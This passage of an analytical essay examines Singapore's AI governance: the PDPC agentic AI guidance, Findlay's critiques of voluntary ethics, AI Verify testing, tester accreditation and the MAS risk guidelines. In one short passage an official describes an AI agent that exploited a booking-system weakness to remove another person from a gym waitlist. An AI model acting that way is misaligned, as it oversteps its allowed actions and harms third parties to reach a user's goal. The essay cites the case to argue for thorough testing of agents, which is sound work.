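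The guidance now has a part for end users, whom the PDPC had neglected, according to the 2020 paper. Organisations should tell customers that they are dealing with an agent, what it is allowed to do, how it uses their data, and whom to contact if they are unhappy with a decision. Where appropriate, customers should be able to set their own limits on what an agent does without asking. Employees who work with agents should learn how agents commonly fail and get enough practice to keep the basic skills that agents might otherwise take over. Workday, which makes human resources software, gives users factsheets stating that its recruiting agent can review candidates but cannot make hiring decisions.

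This addresses much of the complaint about end users, at least for AI agents. But it mostly gives them information and some control over a finished product, with little say in its design. One participant in the pilot had wanted more, and thought the public would resist visual recognition far less if ordinary people were involved earlier.

Companies and government agencies supplied the feedback for the January version, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. More than 60 companies then commented before the May revision. Raji and Bashir, who reviewed 21 academic papers on governing agents, welcome the guidance but call for relevant stakeholders, including developers and users, to take part in governance.

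The 60 companies show that industry is interested, but a company can comment on guidance without following it. The case studies describe how organisations that chose to take part arranged their oversight, but they don't show whether engineers there would behave differently without the guidance. To test this, a researcher could put the pilot's hypotheticals to developers at companies that follow the guidance and at similar companies that don't, and compare what they say they would do and what they think would stop them.

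## Whether voluntary ethics and testing are enough without law

Findlay's second criticism concerns employers' freedom to ignore the government's guidance, which they would have even if every developer in Singapore read it. He wanted legal controls in addition to ethics, and argued for them in a 2020 paper, at a 2021 webinar and in a 2023 interview.

### The limits of voluntary codes

In May 2020, Findlay and Seah wrote that ethics could not replace "harder edged, interventionist strategies that demand compulsory compliance". This was early in the pandemic, when immigration, employment and public order authorities were strictly limiting people's movements. Findlay and Seah argued that major decisions affecting freedom, identity and civil liberties should never rest on "voluntary and non-accountable codes of conduct".

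They were writing about AI ethics in general, so their argument only partly fits the Model Framework. An online shop's recommendations don't threaten anyone's liberty, and although decisions about loans and jobs matter much more, it is debatable whether they involve civil liberties. The PDPC would reject the word "non-accountable", since it calls its approach "accountability-based", but a company that adopts the guidance answers mainly to itself.

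The paper also cites scholars who suspect technology companies of promoting ethics as an alternative to legislation. That charge doesn't fit Singapore well, because a regulator wrote the guidance. But companies there face the same commercial pressure to drop a voluntary standard when it becomes expensive.

### Enforced self-regulation

A footnote in the paper refers readers to an older idea from criminology. In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), John Braithwaite looked for a middle way between detailed government rules and trusting companies to police themselves. He had interviewed more than 200 senior executives and thought companies were often better inspectors than the state. At one drug company's Australian subsidiary, three inspectors from head office arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff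 knew when to expect the visit.

Companies may be more capable of regulating themselves, but not necessarily more willing. Braithwaite thought a voluntary programme would stop violations that cost a company money, and some that made no difference to its finances. It might stop a few profitable ones, if managers wanted to show staff that rules mattered. Beyond that, he expected companies to ignore most of what their inspectors recommended.

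His scheme therefore adds compulsion. The government orders each company to write rules for its own circumstances. Citizens' groups can comment on the rules before a regulator approves them or sends them back if they are too weak. The company then sets up an independent group to inspect its work, and government inspectors check that the group is independent and tough enough. If managers overrule the group, its director has to tell the regulator or face criminal liability. The law punishes violations of the approved rules.

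Under the Model Framework, a lender also decides how to control its own AI, but no regulator has to approve the decision. Braithwaite's scheme might have helped the participant in Findlay and Seah's pilot who objected to a data transfer that broke a protocol, because managers could not have quietly overruled an objection that a compliance group backed.

The scheme would also be slow. Braithwaite reports that American regulators took an average of six months to approve a construction permit for a nuclear plant when only the applicant took part, and 29 months when an outside party had full standing. An AI product could be obsolete by then. He also accepts that the state would have to inspect small firms directly, which would require many inspections in an industry full of start-ups. Findlay and Seah cite the idea but don't work out a version for AI.

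### Doubts about certification

On 26 August 2021, Findlay moderated a webinar on AI regulation in Asia, where Juha Heikkilä, a European Commission official, presented the draft EU AI Act. According to SMU's *The Future of AI Regulation* (2021), a summary of the event, Findlay largely agreed with the EU's proposed bans. They covered harmful subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of children or people with mental disabilities, general social scoring, and most live biometric identification by police in public places.

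Findlay added that two of the four were widely used in Asia. The summary does not identify them, but he then discussed surveillance and mass data sharing. If he meant social scoring and biometric identification, the likely users include governments, and better guidance for companies would do little about government use.

Findlay was more doubtful about certification. People in Singapore were discussing certificates for AI professionals with ethical qualifications and for trustworthy products. He objected that a client could use a certified product for an unsuitable purpose. For example, an accurate certificate that a model ranks job applicants fairly would be almost useless to employees if a client used the model to decide whom to dismiss.

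Another speaker, Ansgar Koene of Ernst & Young, raised the more basic problem that there were no actual standards for auditing AI. Without them, a certifier in 2021 would have had to devise much of the test.

Findlay told the panel that law has limits too, because it often lags behind technology and can lack the language or flexibility to deal with it. He also asked Yong Lim, a law professor in Seoul, whether ethics had worked in Asia as self-regulation. Lim answered that self-regulation can mean something different there. Korean officials regularly intervene in markets through informal guidance, within legal limits, so they may still be watching a company that regulates itself. Lim saw some promise in combining self-regulation with government oversight, as long as companies could predict what the law required.

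In his closing remarks, Findlay said that belief in ethics had changed "remarkably" over the previous two years and that the discussion had moved on to "ethics plus".

### Ethics plus

Findlay explained the phrase more fully in early 2023, soon after he stepped down as CAIDG's director. It means ethical frameworks backed by stronger legal controls. In *What will ethical AI governance in the age of ChatGPT look like?*, an interview for the news site GovInsider, Hirdaramani reports Findlay's view that governments should stop relying solely on ethics and the good behaviour of companies that hold large amounts of data.

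Findlay drew his evidence from the pandemic, when, he said, governments and companies shared personal data on a huge scale and many protections that people would expect from ethical practice "just disappeared". He gave no specific case in the interview, so the claim is hard to check. It is plausible, because an organisation can easily drop a promise when there is no penalty for breaking it. Emergencies weaken legal protections too, but law has the advantage that a government usually has to change it in public.

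Findlay also worried that people were "shovelling data" into chatbots with no idea where their questions went or how ChatGPT was profiling them. If companies sold that data to advertisers, users might be "pummelled" with marketing. He wanted legal controls to protect the data and help users understand what happened to it.

Singapore already had a binding data protection law, so it wasn't relying on ethics alone. Findlay's case would have been stronger if he had identified what that law failed to cover. Without this, "ethics plus" is a direction for policy but leaves open what law Parliament should pass.

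### How AI Verify works

By then Singapore had moved from written guidance to testing. AI Verify, its voluntary toolkit, lets a company check an AI system against governance principles widely accepted internationally. The company completes a checklist about its processes, runs technical tests on the model and produces a report it can show customers or investors.

The early version of AI Verify had tests for fairness, explainability and robustness, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023). It worked on models that sort cases into categories or predict a number, such as a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay. It could not test generative AI. A company could assess itself or have someone independent do it, and the tests did not give a pass or fail result.

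By September 2024, the toolkit also covered applications built on large language models. AI Verify Foundation (2024) lists benchmarks for safety and capability, along with automated red-teaming, in which software probes a model for harmful or unintended output. The checklist in the foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* links each principle to an outcome, a process and evidence. For transparency, for example, the outcome might be that customers know they are talking to a chatbot, the process would be to display a notice, and the evidence could be a screenshot of it.

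Wan Sie Lee, a director at IMDA, defended this approach in the same GovInsider article. She said benchmarks for fairness, explainability and safety often depend on what a system is for, which is a good reason not to set one pass mark for all systems. The tests let outsiders check a company's claims, and their results can help the company improve its system. IMDA also planned to collect good practices from companies in an international pilot, turn them into benchmarks and share these with standards bodies.

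Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* reports that in April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard, based partly on AI Verify, for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. The proposal advances IMDA's plan and begins to fill the gap that Koene described five years earlier.

### What a selective report can hide

Findlay told Hirdaramani that AI Verify was a good starting point but might still be too top-down, because it might not show whether ethical principles had reached developers. He made the same criticism in 2020, but it is weaker against AI Verify. Someone with technical skills has to run the tests, so AI Verify probably comes closer to reaching developers than the Model Framework did. Still, testing a finished model is different from discussing ethics while designing it.

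He also warned that irresponsible companies could evaluate some good practices and leave out others. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for loans. A model approves 300 of the men and 290 of the women, which looks fair. But it approves only 60 of the 200 applicants over 60 (30%), compared with 530 of the 800 younger applicants (66%).

The lender compares men with women, leaves out age and publishes the report. Every figure in it is correct, but a 65-year-old reader would get the wrong impression. The age gap may have a legitimate explanation, such as lower incomes after retirement, but nobody will ask for one without knowing the gap exists. Leaving out age is easier because the lender doesn't have to meet a minimum standard. The usual remedies are to require certain tests or to let someone other than the lender choose them.

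### Giving data subjects a say

Findlay did not expect regulators to fix all this alone. He also promoted digital self-determination, the idea that people should have a say in how their data is used. Presenting the centre's research plans in *CAIDG's World-First in Researching AI and Big Data Regulation*, he described the aim as letting people manage their data in "safe data spaces". For example, a bank customer might let a lender use their salary records for one loan application but not for marketing.

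This would give people more influence than the Model Framework does. The PDPC's advice on explanations and reviews mostly applies after a company has chosen what data to use.

Findlay argued that people have more bargaining power than they think, because companies would collapse if everyone stopped producing data. He pointed to Apple, which changed its operating system to let users refuse tracking. Analysts predicted that this would cost Meta, Facebook's parent company, $10 billion. He also mentioned open finance, which aims to give customers control of their financial data. Banks could benefit too, since customers are well placed to spot mistakes in their own records.

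The Apple case shows that many people will refuse tracking if refusing is easy, but they relied on Apple to make it easy. One person who stops using Facebook has almost no effect on Meta. Hirdaramani adds the example of workers in Amsterdam who sued Uber over its lack of transparency. They had organised, as Findlay hoped data subjects would, but they won by going to court. Digital self-determination seems to need either a powerful company on the user's side or a law that people can enforce, so it is a poor substitute for ethics plus.

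### Testing guidance and accredited testers in 2026

Singapore expanded its testing programme on 14 October 2026. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that IMDA issued a guide to testing AI agents before deployment. Under the guide, an organisation identifies the risks, designs tests, analyses the results and logs, and then keeps monitoring and retesting the agent.

IMDA wants testers to examine everything an agent does during a task as well as the final result. Its chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, described an agent that exploited a weakness in a gym's booking system to remove someone else from a waitlist. A tester who checked only whether the user had moved up the list might have passed that agent.

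The guide is no more binding than AI Verify. AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* calls IMDA's earlier kit for testing applications built on language models "voluntary guidelines", and the new kit is also guidance. The chatbot information card that Singapore introduced in July 2026 is voluntary too, so the companies that users most need to know about can decline to provide one.

The same day's accreditation scheme is more relevant to Findlay's doubts. The digital minister had announced it in May, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation checks a testing firm's technical skills, finances and operations before accrediting it for a year. The first five firms were AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The scheme does not require any company to hire them to test its systems.

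Findlay had worried about certificates for products and professionals. Singapore accredits the testing firm instead. The AI Verify Foundation warns in its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. An assessment doesn't cover differences in how a client deploys the system, or changes made after the test. The client remains responsible for those risks. The foundation thus concedes Findlay's point about redeployment. Someone who uses a hiring model to choose whom to dismiss needs a new test, but the scheme can't make them get one.

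Accredited testers should help more with selective reporting, because an outside firm with a reputation to protect is less likely than a lender to hide an awkward result. But each assessment covers an "agreed scope", so the lender could still ask for a comparison of men and women but not of age groups. The firm has to document the scope, which helps careful readers only if they can see the documents.

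### Guidelines that a regulator supervises

Banks face more pressure because the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises the financial sector, issued guidelines on managing AI risk on 7 October 2026. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* that they cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. MAS expects boards and senior managers to oversee AI risks, with clear accountability. Institutions should manage those risks from development to use, in proportion to how they use AI. They have until October 2027 to meet the first set of expectations and until October 2028 to meet the rest.

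MAS also holds institutions accountable for the AI in their services when other companies developed or operate it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). This deals with redeployment better than a certificate can, because a bank that buys a model and uses it for a new purpose is still accountable for it.

The MAS guidelines are not law. According to *Consequences of regulatory breach*, a guide by the law firm Baker McKenzie, ignoring them is not a crime and carries no civil penalty. However, MAS may consider poor compliance when it assesses an institution's risk, and may require the institution to fix the problem. A bank therefore has a much stronger reason to follow the MAS guidelines than an online shop has to follow the Model Framework.

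Of Singapore's measures in 2026, this one most resembles enforced self-regulation. Each bank works out its own controls, and a regulator can examine them and require changes. Unlike in Braithwaite's scheme, MAS does not have to approve the controls in advance, and the law does not punish a bank just for breaking them. The approach would also be hard to copy in sectors without a supervisor like MAS.

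### Findlay's forecast for Asia

In the 2023 interview, Findlay predicted that Asian societies would start to question whether ethical frameworks were enough to manage how AI platforms use data. He thought countries might develop their own regulation, partly because Asia did not lead in developing the technology and could assert itself through governance instead. He also expected local values to shape the rules. Buddhist societies might emphasise compassion more than rights, and Malaysia and Singapore might emphasise community solidarity.

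Vietnam is good evidence for the first part, since it passed a general AI law in December 2025, a year after South Korea did. The evidence for local values is weaker, because Vietnam's law sorts AI systems by risk, much as the EU's does.

Singapore's government is considering stronger safeguards, but the country still has no general AI law. Findlay did not say which countries would legislate or when, so Singapore's position doesn't prove him wrong. Differences between national rules may be expensive for businesses. Hirdaramani warned that companies might have to build new versions of their products to comply, and a company that sells AI in both Vietnam and Singapore now has to follow a general AI law in Vietnam and mostly guidance in Singapore.
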